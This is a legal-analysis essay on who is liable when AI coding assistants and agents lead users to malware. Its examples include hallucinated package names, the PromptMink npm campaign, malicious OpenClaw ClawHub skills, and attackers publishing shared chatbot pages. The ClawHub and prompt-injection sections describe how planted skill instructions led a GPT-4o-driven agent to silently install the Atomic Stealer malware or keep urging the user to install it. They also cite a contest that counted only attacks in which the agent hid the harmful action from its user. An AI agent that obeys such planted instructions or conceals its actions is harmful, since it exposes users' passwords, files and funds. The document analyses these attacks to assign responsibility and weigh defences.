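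The readers had a stronger argument in cases where several courts had treated aeronautical charts as products. In *Fluor v. Jeppesen* (1985), for example, the chart left out the highest land near a landing site. Sneed accepted these decisions because a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, whereas the encyclopedia was like a book about how to use one. He added that another example might be "computer software that fails to yield the result for which it was designed".

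An install command seems closer to the chart than to the encyclopedia, because nobody reads it for its ideas. A developer copies it into a terminal and runs it, or an agent runs it before anyone has read it. The comparison with a book would be much better if the assistant had discussed the merits of several libraries and left the choice to the developer. Many answers contain both a discussion and a command, and a court might well treat the two differently.

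In more recent decisions, courts distinguish an app's design from its content. The Dispatch describes rulings that the games *Mortal Kombat* and *Dungeons & Dragons* were not products, because the claims concerned ideas in the games. Courts have treated the Lyft and Grindr apps as products in cases about how the apps worked.

A federal judge in Florida applied this distinction to a chatbot in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot, killed himself. In May 2025 the judge let most of her claims go ahead. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes the judge's holding that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The judge also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's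 output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

*Garcia* is useful to the developer but is not strong authority. The judge had to assume that the mother's allegations were true. National Law Review notes that she refused to certify an early appeal in July 2025. The parties settled in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the decision. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes the case as part of a trend that began with social media platforms.

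California's courts may add to that trend in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a coordinated group of suits against OpenAI. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) counts twelve of them. The plaintiffs blame ChatGPT's design for harm to users' mental health and physical safety, so even a ruling that ChatGPT is a product might say little about a bad command. (The EU's new product liability directive expressly covers software, though not information as such.)

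Much would depend on whether the developer describes the defect as one of content (the package name was wrong) or design (the assistant shows install commands without checking the package). The defendant will object that anyone can redescribe a wrong answer as a missing check, which would leave little of the rule in *Winter*. That objection is good against most claims about AI answers, but it is weaker here because a registry is a finite list, and software can check whether a name is on it, and when someone registered it, without judging any ideas.

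*Garcia* also bears on which company he could sue. The judge allowed a claim against Google as a component maker, based on allegations that Google had contributed the underlying AI technology and taken a substantial part in integrating it. A component maker is liable if its part was defective and caused the harm, or if it substantially participated in an integration that made the finished product defective. A model provider that only sells access to a general-purpose model could argue that neither applies. The integrator is easier to hold liable because it decides how the model's answer is handled before the user sees it. If one company built both the model and the assistant, as is common, it cannot use this defence.

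### Would a safer design have helped?

In many states, a claimant who alleges a design defect must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. California's rule is more generous to claimants. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its design caused the injury and the maker cannot show that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Even in California, a cheap and effective alternative would be the developer's best evidence against the maker.

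The simplest alternative is to look up each package before showing the command. This takes very little effort. Churilov sent the registries 14,821 requests over two days without any server errors or refusals.

A more thorough method prevents the model from writing an invented name. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that works because language models write in small pieces called tokens and score every possible next token. The software detects when the model is writing an install command. Once the model starts on a package name, the software rules out every token that could not lead to a name on an approved list, and the model can end the name only where it matches an entry. The experiments used a list of 706,618 PyPI packages.

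PackMonitor cut the share of invented packages from between 3.25% and 8.39% to zero on five small open models from 2023 and 2024. Answers took 7% to 28% longer, at most about 0.6 seconds, and scores on a standard coding test did not change. Retraining reduced one model's share of invented packages from 16.14% to 2.66%, but its coding score fell from 72.6% to 45.7%. PackMonitor's short delay is easy to justify, but a court would hardly expect a company to accept such a large drop in coding performance.

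PackMonitor has practical limits. Liu and colleagues tested it only on `pip install` commands in chat answers, not on coding agents or the files in which larger projects list their packages. The method also needs access to the model's token scores, which a model provider has. A tool integrator that rents a model over the internet usually can't control the scores closely enough and would have to rely on lookups. Forcing the model to choose a real name could also do harm if it picks an unsuitable or malicious package where an invented name would have produced an error.

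Defendants may add that their competitors don't run such checks either, which helps their case but doesn't decide it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though few owners supplied radios at the time.

Causation is a bigger problem for the developer. As long as nobody has registered the invented name, the install fails and he loses only a few minutes. Once an attacker has registered it, the install is dangerous, but a registry check finds the package and does not flag it. Hillah and colleagues call such checks "structurally blind" to these packages, and PackMonitor would miss them too if its list is up to date. So the two designs that are easiest to prove feasible would probably not have prevented his loss. A list made before the attacker registered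 the name would have blocked the package, but it would also block every legitimate package published since.

He therefore needs to propose a design that still works after the attacker has registered the name. The tool could check the package's age and author. Hillah and colleagues built a detector that treats a package as suspicious if it is less than 180 days old and has another warning sign, such as no named author. It flagged two real packages but gave each only about a 30% chance of being a problem, and the researchers do not accuse either of being malicious. Such weak evidence could justify warning the user but would hardly justify blocking the package. A tool could also wait a few weeks before recommending any new package, so that malware scanners have time to examine it.

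The developer's best proposal, which neither paper tested, may be for the model provider to run the attacker's search itself and list the package names its model invents before anyone registers them. A package that later appears under one of those names deserves suspicion, however professional it looks. A search costs roughly $1,160, which any large AI company can afford, although the provider would have to repeat it for each new model and would miss some names. Checking public databases of known malware is even easier, so an assistant's maker would have little excuse if the assistant recommended a package already listed in one.

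The companies would also blame the attacker. But package names need checking because criminals register them, so the developer can rely on the case of the decorator who left the front door unlocked.

Even if he proposes a convincing safer design, he could lose because of the kind of harm he suffered. In *Seely v. White Motor* (1965), California's Supreme Court limited strict liability to physical injury and property damage, and left other commercial losses to warranty law. Other states have similar rules. If the malware had wiped his hard drive, he could argue that it damaged his property. The stolen cryptocurrency is a harder case, and the cost of compensating his clients looks like pure economic loss. This limit may matter more in practice than the debate about products and information, because most security breaches don't injure anyone or damage physical property.

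### Warnings and the developer's own checks

A product can also be defective because it lacks a warning about a danger that users would not recognise. Tool makers will cite the instruction in their terms to check the output, but such a general warning gives a developer almost no information about a particular command. The developer would know what to check if the tool noted beside the command that the package was three weeks old and had no named author.

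The court in *Winter* refused to require publishers to give warnings, because the publisher, Putnam, would have had to investigate the whole book to know what to warn about. That reasoning is much weaker here, because software can quickly look up a package's age in the registry. Putnam had also bought finished copies from a British publisher and neither wrote nor edited the text, whereas the assistant company's own system made up the package name.

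Experienced programmers would have more trouble with this claim. Under *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), a manufacturer in California need not warn trained users about dangers that people in their trade should already know. Slopsquatting is probably well enough known among security specialists to count as such a danger for them. It is much less clear that an ordinary web developer should know about it, and a shop owner building a first app with AI almost certainly would not.

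The same differences affect how much of the loss the user should bear. In California and most other states, comparative fault applies to product liability too. Opening the package's registry page takes a minute and usually shows when the package appeared and who published it. A professional who skips this step and installs an unfamiliar package on a computer that holds his clients' passwords has been careless, and his clients could reasonably say so.

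The tool's maker should not be able to rely heavily on this argument, however, because it sells the assistant as a way to avoid looking things up. Hillah and colleagues cite an experiment in which programmers with AI assistants wrote less secure code than others but believed it was more secure. Such misplaced trust is foreseeable. If an agent installed the package by itself, the user's only mistake may have been leaving automatic installation on, and the integrator chose whether it was on by default.

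### The registry's part

A federal safe harbour would probably defeat most claims against the registry, even though it published the malware and delivered it to the developer's computer. Rules about sellers of products also fit PyPI and npm poorly, because both let the public download packages for free.

Reviewing every upload would be expensive, since PyPI lists about 857,000 package names and npm about 4.2 million. It would also slow publishing, and much of the registries' value comes from letting anyone publish quickly. Reserving dangerous names would cost far less, and both registries already do this to some extent. When npm removes malware, it often puts a harmless placeholder under the same name. PyPI keeps a list of prohibited names, and its security team told Churilov that 41 of the names he had reported could still be registered under its rules.

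A report like his changes the registry's position somewhat, because it gives the registry a specific list of dangerous names. Without one, a claimant could argue only that the registry should have guessed which names were dangerous. Once the registry has the list, leaving those names open for anyone to register is a decision about a known risk. The registry may have good reasons to leave them open, since an honest programmer might want one. Marketplaces that distribute add-ons for AI agents face similar choices.

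### PromptMink: a malicious package that did exist

Some bad suggestions involve real packages. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes a campaign called PromptMink that used packages published on npm. Pezo works for ReversingLabs, which sells malware detection tools, and attributes the campaign to Famous Chollima, a hacking group linked to North Korea.

The attackers published their packages in two layers. The outer packages offered functions for cryptocurrency projects and contained no malicious code. They depended on inner packages that stole passwords and wallet keys, so anyone who installed an outer package also installed an inner one. When npm removed an inner package on 7 October 2025, the attackers published the same code under a new name that day, without having to rebuild the reputation of the outer packages.

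On 28 February 2026, a code change to openpaw-graveyard, a cryptocurrency trading agent, added one of the outer packages. The project's records list Claude Opus as a co-author of the change. A bot on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, had mentioned using the same package in January. Pezo thinks the attackers wrote their documentation to appeal to coding agents, and points out that they could test it on the agents before publishing.

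The record of the change is less damaging to Anthropic than the report's title suggests. It shows that Claude helped write the change, but not whether Claude or the developer chose the package. Pezo also doesn't identify anyone who lost money through the trading agent. If someone did, Anthropic could argue that a careful person might have chosen the same package, because the package's own code was clean. Pezo's view that the campaign fooled coding agents more easily than it fooled people would weaken that argument.

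A registry lookup or PackMonitor would have accepted the outer package, because it existed. A waiting period of a few weeks would not have blocked it either, since its first version dated from the previous autumn. The alternative design in this case would be to scan a package and all its dependencies before adding it to a project. That was feasible in February, because ReversingLabs had been detecting malicious versions of the inner package since October and lets developers connect their tools to its scan results for free. The company does, however, have an obvious interest in saying that such scans are necessary.

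People who ran the trading agent would not have seen any suggestion from Claude. They would probably sue the agent's publisher first, and ask why it had not scanned an unfamiliar package before adding it to software that could spend their money.

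## Malicious add-ons for the OpenClaw agent

OpenClaw, the open-source agent that The Information compared Meta's in-house tool to, has a marketplace for add-ons called ClawHub. In early 2026 almost anyone could publish there, much as on PyPI or npm, and criminals uploaded hundreds of malicious add-ons.

The software engineer Peter Steinberger first released OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot, according to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*. It runs on the user's own computer, takes requests through chat apps such as Telegram and Signal, and can clear an inbox, buy things or manage a calendar. Users connect an AI model of their choice, such as Claude, GPT-4o or DeepSeek. The OpenClaw project is therefore the tool integrator, and it is also the platform because it runs ClawHub.

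OpenClaw's add-ons, called skills, are folders that give the agent new abilities, such as summarising YouTube videos. Each skill contains instructions in ordinary language for the model to read, and often some code. Tom's Hardware's *Malicious OpenClaw ‘skill’ targets crypto users on ClawHub* explains that once a user installs a skill, it can access the computer's files and the internet.

### How the skills delivered malware

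The security company Trend Micro traced one version of the attack. The skill's instructions looked ordinary, except for a note that the user first had to install a program called OpenClawCLI from a linked page. The agent opened the page and found a setup command. If the model followed the instruction, the agent ran the command, which downloaded Atomic Stealer, malware that steals information from Macs.

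The Mac's built-in security check rejected the downloaded file. A user who continued saw a fake dialogue box asking for a password. A final prompt asked for control of Finder, the Mac's file manager, which some OpenClaw users had probably allowed already. The malware then copied passwords, documents, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets and sent them to the attackers.

Oren Yomtov, a researcher at the security company Koi, audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub with help from his own OpenClaw agent. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reports 341 malicious skills, 335 of them apparently from one campaign. Many included instructions for users to paste a command themselves. Trend Micro identified 39 skills that pushed a fake program called OpenClawCLI, but says they overlap heavily with Koi's 341.

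By 16 February Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. *ClawHavoc*, by the Chinese security company Antiy, later put the total over ClawHub's history at at least 1,184. *ClawdPwned*, an academic audit of 2,556 skills, classed only 49 as likely malicious. The counts seem to depend heavily on the date and each team's criteria.

These figures do not show how many people lost anything. One publisher's skills had almost 7,000 downloads, according to OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026), but a download doesn't mean that the malware ran.

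### One skill, two models

Trend Micro tried the attack with two models. With Claude Opus 4.5, the agent detected the trick and stopped the installation. With GPT-4o, it either installed the skill silently or kept prompting the user to install the extra software.

Both models are now old, and they were not close rivals, because GPT-4o came out in May 2024, about eighteen months before Claude Opus 4.5. Trend Micro also doesn't report how many times it ran each model or with what settings. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic, but better evidence that the choice of model can determine whether the same agent, with the same skill, installs malware.

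Larger tests of a related attack, prompt injection, support the same conclusion. The attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. OpenClaw's documentation page *Prompt injection* cites a contest with 272,000 attempts, in which attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at the lower rate, 10,000 attacks would succeed about 50 times. The organisers counted an attack as successful only if the agent also hid the harmful action from the user, so the agents may have taken harmful actions more often than this.

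### What the integrator could have done

The web developer who installed an invented package had trouble proposing a safer design that would have prevented his loss. An OpenClaw user who lost passwords while using GPT-4o could more easily propose one, because Trend Micro saw another model stop the same attack.

OpenClaw's developers could reply that the user chose the model. A court would be unlikely to expect a ban on weak models, because stronger ones tend to cost more and some people run a small one on their own computer for privacy. A narrower restriction is easier to defend. OpenClaw could let any model chat and read, but stop weak ones from running commands unless the user approves each command or the agent works in a sandbox, an isolated space that limits what a program can reach.

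The developers already give similar advice. They call model choice the "first and cheapest layer" of defence and tell users not to give older or weaker models access to tools. They advise anyone who must use a small model to turn on sandboxing and restrict permissions, but sandboxing is off by default. OpenClaw has to identify the model it connects to, so the developers could have made it apply their advice automatically. Rating every new model would be tedious for a volunteer project, but OpenClaw could treat any model not on a short approved list as weak. A user who overrode these restrictions after a clear warning would have a much weaker claim.

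This advice comes from documentation that was online in September 2026, so it can't prove what the developers knew in January. But the general danger was already publicly known in January. In *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026), published on 30 January, the programmer Simon Willison called OpenClaw his "current pick for most likely to result in a Challenger disaster" because of prompt injection.

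Permissions matter at least as much as a better model, because they limit the damage when the model fails. OpenClaw's developers acknowledge published results in which attackers who adapted to the best defences succeeded more than 80% of the time. A sandbox would probably have contained the silent installation, but it would have done less for a user whom the agent kept urging to install the program, since the user could have installed it outside the sandbox. *ClawdPwned* recommends that each skill declare in advance what it needs to access, and that users confirm each action. Too many confirmations, though, would encourage users to approve everything.

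### The provider of the weaker model

OpenAI would have good defences to a claim over GPT-4o. It released the model long before OpenClaw existed, and it did not decide that the model should run commands on someone's Mac. Under the component-maker test in *Garcia*, OpenAI would argue that the model was not defective and that the company took no substantial part in the integration. A newer model's better performance also does not prove that an older one is defective. For products, the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 expressly bars inferring a defect solely because later versions are safer.

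That defence fits a car better than a hosted model. A carmaker loses control of a car when it sells it, but OpenAI runs GPT-4o on its own computers for every user request and can add a warning or withdraw the model at any time. A claimant could therefore argue that the court should judge the model by what OpenAI knew on the day of the attack rather than in May 2024.

Even on that view, a duty to withdraw old models seems too demanding, because withdrawing a model can break products that businesses have built around it. A duty to warn is more plausible, since it would take very little effort to notify developers that a model resists malicious instructions poorly and should not run commands unsupervised. The claimant would still have to show that OpenClaw's developers or the user would have acted on the warning.

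### The marketplace's duty to check

When OpenSourceMalware examined ClawHub in early February, it found no sign that anyone was scanning skills. Many of the malicious instructions were in plain text in the first paragraph of the file. Of the 386 malicious skills OpenSourceMalware counted, one account had published 354, including 28 copies of the same "auto-updater". Limiting near-identical uploads from one account would have required no expertise in malware and would at least have slowed the attackers.

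The project's liability probably depends on when it learned of the problem. For the first few days, ClawHub's operators could plead ignorance, as the cinema's owners did in *Smith v Littlewoods*. OpenSourceMalware then contacted them repeatedly, but most of the skills were still available when it updated its post on 3 February, which makes that defence much weaker. An American safe harbour might protect the project as a host of other people's skills, but it would not obviously cover the design of the project's own agent.

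Secure Blink's *Open Claw Marketplace Flooded with 341 Malicious Skills* dates ClawHub's new feature for reporting suspicious skills to 2 or 3 February. Later that month OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, would check every skill, using an AI model to analyse what the skill does. ClawHub now automatically approves skills with a benign result, adds a warning to suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It repeats the scans daily. The developers told users that a clean scan does not make a skill safe. VirusTotal had labelled the skill in Trend Micro's analysis as benign.

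Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May. At least one that used the familiar fake prerequisite had passed ClawHub's automated audit. Another contained 22 megabytes of filler, which made it too large for many scanners to process. The security company JFrog had exposed that skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. ClawHub announced further screening with NVIDIA on 1 June.

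ClawHub's conduct in the two months after JFrog's disclosure may be the best evidence that it was negligent. By then it had a scanning system and a way to block skills, and a public report had named the file. In American courts, someone compromised in January generally can't use the February improvements to prove earlier negligence, because allowing that would discourage repairs. But someone compromised in May could use them to show what the project already knew and could do.

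The "Pass" label also creates a new legal risk for the project. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeals court allowed a woman who had slipped in new shoes to sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* for negligent misrepresentation, because the magazine had given the shoes its seal of approval. A user could argue that ClawHub's label was a similar endorsement. The argument is weaker than hers because the developers had warned users not to rely on scans and stolen data is not a physical injury. Courts should probably ask whether the checks were careful, not just whether they failed, because otherwise a marketplace could make itself safer from lawsuits by checking nothing.

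OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* lists further controls, including a rule that a publisher's GitHub account must be at least 14 days old. It still rates malicious skills as a critical risk, because an installed skill runs with all the agent's privileges and without a sandbox of its own. It lists sandboxing for skills as an immediate priority, and a future claimant would quote that if the project delayed.

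### What the user had been told

Before the campaign became widely known, OpenClaw's security documentation warned users to treat skills as trusted code, because installing one was equivalent to letting it run programs on the computer. A user who installed a stranger's skill after reading this took a known risk, so a court would normally reduce their award.

However, the phrase "trusted code" is ambiguous. To a security engineer, it means code the system will not restrain, so people should install it only if they have good reason to trust its author. An ordinary reader could easily think it means the code is safe. TechRadar's *What are OpenClaw Skills?* reports that the documentation says to treat third-party skills as *untrusted* code and read them first. The practical advice is the same, but few people who want an agent to manage their calendar could judge a skill by reading it.

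How the program was installed would matter more than what the documentation said. A user who pasted an unreadable command, ignored the Mac's warning and typed in a password made several mistakes. If the agent installed the program silently, the user made fewer, although entering the password would still be one. The case is harder if the agent repeatedly urged the user to install the program. OpenClaw's developers would then be relying on a general warning in the documentation that their own product contradicted as the user was deciding, and a court should give that warning much less weight.

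### Amazon v. Perplexity

OpenClaw's developers might also argue that whatever the agent does on a user's computer is legally the user's own act. A recent appeals court ruling gives this argument some support, but mostly outside negligence law.

Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a browser with an optional Assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, and a similar Californian statute. The federal law lets a company sue someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, obtains information and causes a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. A district court barred the Assistant from Amazon accounts in March 2026. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, lifted the ban on 4 August. It left its own ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's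 *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The decision depended on how the Assistant works, which *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes. Comet runs on the user's computer and requests pages from Amazon like any other browser. The Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions about where to go next. Those servers never contact Amazon directly. The judges held that the law applies to a person who accesses a computer, and that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The person who accessed Amazon's computers was therefore the user, not Perplexity.

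OpenClaw also runs on the user's computer, and a hosted model receives information from it and sends back instructions. On this reasoning, neither the project nor the model provider would normally be "accessing" a website that the agent visits. Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit*, contrasts this with the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988. Its author released it himself, so there was no user in between.

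In a negligence claim, however, the victim argues that OpenClaw's developers designed a tool carelessly, and does not need to show that they accessed anything. Similarly, the maker of a faulty ladder can be liable even though the customer climbed it. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the judges expressly left open whether "in other contexts, including tort claims, Perplexity can avoid liability". Calling an agent a tool might slightly help a claimant, because it makes the agent sound more like a product and rules out blaming it as an independent wrongdoer.

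The hacking law would be of little use against OpenClaw's developers because it expressly excludes civil claims for negligent software design. The victim could use it to sue the attackers if anyone could find them.

The ruling could matter more if the malware used a victim's agent to break into a client's system. The client might cite *Amazon v. Perplexity* to argue that the victim, as the agent's user, accessed that system. That claim should fail under the federal law, which requires intentional access, but the client could still bring a separate negligence claim against the victim. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting alongside McCarthy, expects courts to look more closely at what agent companies do for their users. He thinks a company that does enough may become the legally relevant actor, although nobody yet knows how much is enough.

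### Can an open-source project pay?

The OpenClaw project gives its software away under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence that disclaims all warranties and liability. A court might refuse to enforce such a broad disclaimer against a consumer, and the disclaimer would not bind a victim's clients. But even a victim who wins against OpenClaw may collect very little if the project lacks money or insurance.

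Individual contributors are poor targets too. Hundreds of people may have written parts of a popular program, and someone who improved the calendar feature is not at fault for an unsafe way of loading skills. If a nonprofit runs the project, the federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 generally protects its unpaid volunteers, but not the organisation, from claims of ordinary negligence. Steinberger is easier to identify, since he created the software and publicly answered for ClawHub. In February 2026 he announced that he was joining OpenAI and OpenClaw would move to a foundation, which OpenAI said it would support. Supporting a foundation does not by itself make a company liable for the foundation's debts.

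A business that sells OpenClaw as a service would be a better defendant. It chooses the default model and permissions for its customers, can buy insurance, and can't claim to be a volunteer. For people who installed the free version themselves, the model provider may be the only other party with substantial assets.

Suppose a user in California loses $100,000, and a court assigns 60% of the fault to the OpenClaw project, 10% to the model provider and 30% to the user. The user's share of the fault reduces the award to $70,000. If the project has no money, California's joint liability for economic losses would in principle let the user collect the full $70,000 from the provider.

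The model provider's contract would probably prevent a user from recovering the full loss from it. Users who connect a hosted model to OpenClaw usually open an account with the provider and accept its terms. Under a liability cap like the one in OpenAI's business agreement, a user who had paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240.

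## Shared chatbot pages that led Mac users to malware

In another set of attacks, the victims only searched Google and opened a public page on a chatbot's website. Anyone can open such a page without an account or contract, so the chatbot company may not be able to rely on a liability cap.

Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust* describes a case the security company investigated on 5 December 2025. The victim searched for "Clear disk space on macOS". Two links at the top of Google's results led to AI conversations, one on ChatGPT's website and one on the website of Grok, xAI's chatbot. The victim opened the ChatGPT page, read its numbered instructions and pasted its command into Terminal, the Mac program for typed commands. The command installed Atomic Stealer, the same malware the OpenClaw skills delivered. It asked for the Mac's password and used it to take full control of the computer.

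The page was a real ChatGPT conversation that attackers had published at a public address using ChatGPT's sharing feature. According to Malwarebytes' *Google ads funnel Mac users to poisoned AI chats* (2025), the attackers prompted ChatGPT until it produced a suitable guide, then shared a short, clean version that hid how they had obtained it. Huntress found near-identical instructions on Grok, and similar searches brought up the same kind of result. Other researchers found shared ChatGPT pages that posed as installation guides for OpenAI's Atlas browser.

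By May 2026, attackers were using Claude's sharing feature in the same way. According to TechRepublic's *Mac Users Warned Over Fake Claude Install Instructions*, the security engineer Berk Albayrak first flagged one of the shared pages, a fake "Apple Support" guide to installing Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. ThaiCERT, Thailand's national cybersecurity team, published an alert titled *Hackers Abuse Google Ads and Claude.ai Chat Feature to Trick macOS Users* on 12 May 2026.

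Trend Micro's *Threat Actors Abuse claude.ai Shared Chat for ClickFix Malvertising Campaign* follows one campaign from April to June. The attackers began with fake download sites and moved to Claude's website on 6 May, where they published at least 45 malicious conversations in the first phase and 61 in the next. Trend Micro counts more than 2,000 victims, but its figures record visits, so the number of infected computers is probably smaller. About 630 of the visits were to Claude pages. Anthropic banned the accounts and disabled the conversations after Trend Micro notified it. But Huntress' *How a Google Search for Claude Led to MacSync* reports that one of its customers fell for a similar Claude page in July.

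### What each party did

The attacker planned the fraud, steered the conversation and arranged for people to find it. The model wrote at least some of the text, although the command almost certainly came from the attacker, because it contacted a server the attacker controlled. Readers of the ChatGPT page also saw claims that the procedure "safely removes" files and "does not touch your personal data", and few people would have pasted the command without some such reassurance.

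OpenAI supplied the model and hosted the page, so it was the model provider, tool integrator and platform. Anthropic had the same roles in the Claude cases, and it also added a safety banner above the July conversation. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn this fake Claude install guide*, the banner described the page as a copy of a chat between Claude and "Apple Support", a display name the attacker had chosen.

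Victims reached the pages through Google, but accounts differ on how. Huntress called the December links "highly ranked" and blamed manipulation of the search results. A Mac specialist repeated the search for Eclectic Light's *How online search and AI can install malware* and found the ChatGPT link at the top of the sponsored results. Huntress also noted that the links appeared above the ordinary results, which suggests they were advertisements. The Claude pages in the campaign Trend Micro described clearly relied on paid links.

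Google has more opportunity to prevent the harm when a link is paid, because it can identify the advertiser and review the advertisement before anyone sees it. But 404 Media's *A Top Google Search Result for Claude Plugins Was Planted by Hackers* describes a malicious advertisement in March 2026 from an advertiser whose identity Google had verified. Google removed it after a reader complained, and said that it catches the vast majority of such advertisements before they run. TechRadar's *Some Mac users think they're installing OpenAI Codex* reports that criminals also use stolen advertising accounts. In those cases, having verified the account owner's identity offers very little protection.

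Finally, the user ran the command and typed in a password.

### Section 230, element by element

In the United States, both companies would first rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the 1996 safe harbour that would also protect package registries from most claims. To use it, a company must meet three conditions.

First, it must be a provider or user of an "interactive computer service", which includes practically any website that many people can reach. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would easily qualify.

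Second, the claim must treat the company as the publisher or speaker of the harmful material. Courts look at the duty behind a claim rather than its label. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), people who lost money to scam advertisements on Facebook sued Meta. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 bars a claim if the alleged duty would require a company to monitor other people's content. It let the plaintiffs pursue their argument that Meta had broken its promise to act against such advertisements, because a company chooses what to promise.

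Third, the material must come from "another information content provider". *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026), a post on Tushnet's blog, quotes the statutory definition, which covers anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the material. One page can therefore have two providers, and a company that is one of them has no protection for that page.

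Almost every website contributes something to what its users post, if only a text box, so courts need a way to decide which contributions count. In the Ninth Circuit, a company counts as a co-developer of content if it materially contributed to whatever allegedly makes that content unlawful. The test comes from *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), which concerned a flat-sharing site that made people state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to filter listings. The court held that the site had helped develop that allegedly discriminatory content. The site was still protected for what people wrote in an open comments box, because it had done nothing to encourage discrimination there.

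### The AI company as host and author

The standard case for protection from liability is a site that displays a stranger's post, and a chatbot answering its user is close to the opposite. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that generating text makes an AI company a content creator, and a Munich court has held that Google's AI answers are Google's own words. The shared page fits neither case, because the host's model wrote it at an attacker's prompting and the attacker then published it to strangers.

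OpenAI would argue that only the attacker counts as the author. The court in *Roommates.com* also said that a company does not develop unlawful content merely by offering neutral tools that someone misuses. ChatGPT will write a cleaning guide for anyone, and the attacker supplied the part that made this one harmful. OpenAI could also cite *Carafano v. Metrosplash* (2003), in which a stranger created a fake dating profile of an actress. The Ninth Circuit protected the dating site, even though its questionnaire shaped the profile, because the stranger chose the answers.

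Unlike a questionnaire, ChatGPT writes sentences. If the attacker asked for a guide and ChatGPT composed the assurance that the command was safe, it wrote part of the deception. Fraud depends on making a harmful thing look harmless, so the assurance seems to be a material contribution to the unlawful conduct. OpenAI's position would be much better if the attacker had dictated the whole text and told ChatGPT to repeat it. The full conversation would show which happened, but the victim never saw anything the attacker removed before sharing it.

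The closest rulings concern Meta's advertising tools. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), scammers impersonated a prominent businessman in advertisements for sham cryptocurrency investments. The judge found a factual dispute over Meta's part in creating the advertisements, because its tools, including generative AI, could rearrange and optimise what advertisers supplied. In March 2026, another judge in the same district allowed negligence and other claims to proceed in *Bouck v. Meta*, a suit over fraudulent investment advertisements. The judge found these allegations "stronger" than Forrest's, according to the passages that The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reproduces.

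The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter call it unprecedented that the judge in *Bouck* concluded advertisements generated with Meta's AI tools could be Meta's own creation. They think the judge could have stopped after finding material contribution. The victim of a shared chatbot page would cite both conclusions and arguably has a stronger case, because an advertising tool may only adjust a scammer's material, while a chatbot can write a whole guide from a short request.

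*Bouck* is a weak precedent, however, because it is a trial judge's ruling on unproven allegations. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that the judge dismissed the case in June because federal securities law displaced the claims. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* finds no fixed rule in these cases for how much AI assistance is too much. It also cites a 2024 decision that a website kept its protection when it used generative AI to moderate content. A court could accept *Bouck*'s reasoning and still decide that a shared page belongs to the person who prompted it.

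A victim might avoid the authorship question by suing over the design of the sharing feature. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit allowed such a claim over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. The plaintiffs' sons had died in a car crash at over 100 miles an hour, and the danger did not depend on what anyone had posted. In *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), the same court rejected design claims over the app's matching of a 15-year-old with adults, because Grindr could have avoided liability only by policing its users' communications. The danger of a shared page also depends on its content, so a claim that Anthropic should have scanned shared conversations for Terminal commands would probably fail for the same reason.

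The banner is a stronger basis for a claim against Anthropic. Anthropic wrote it, and could have refused the name "Apple Support" or marked display names as unverified, neither of which required reading any conversation. Anthropic would answer that the software only repeated what the attacker had typed. That defence might succeed under Section 230, but it would be awkward because the banner was a safety notice.

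### Google's ranked and paid links

Google has a simpler defence, because its own AI did not write the harmful page. Ranking other people's pages is a typical publisher's decision, which Section 230 protects in most courts. The main contrary case is *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), in which the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, treated the app's recommendation of a dangerous video to a ten-year-old as TikTok's own speech. The court suggested that it might have ruled differently if she had found the video by searching. The Mac users did search, so *Anderson* is of limited help to them.

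Section 230 does not exclude advertisements, so it can protect a platform even when the platform was paid to run the content. In *Goddard v. Google* (2009), a federal judge in California dismissed a suit over fraudulent mobile-phone advertisements that Google had sold. The plaintiff pointed out that Google's software suggested keywords to advertisers, but the judge considered the software a neutral tool.

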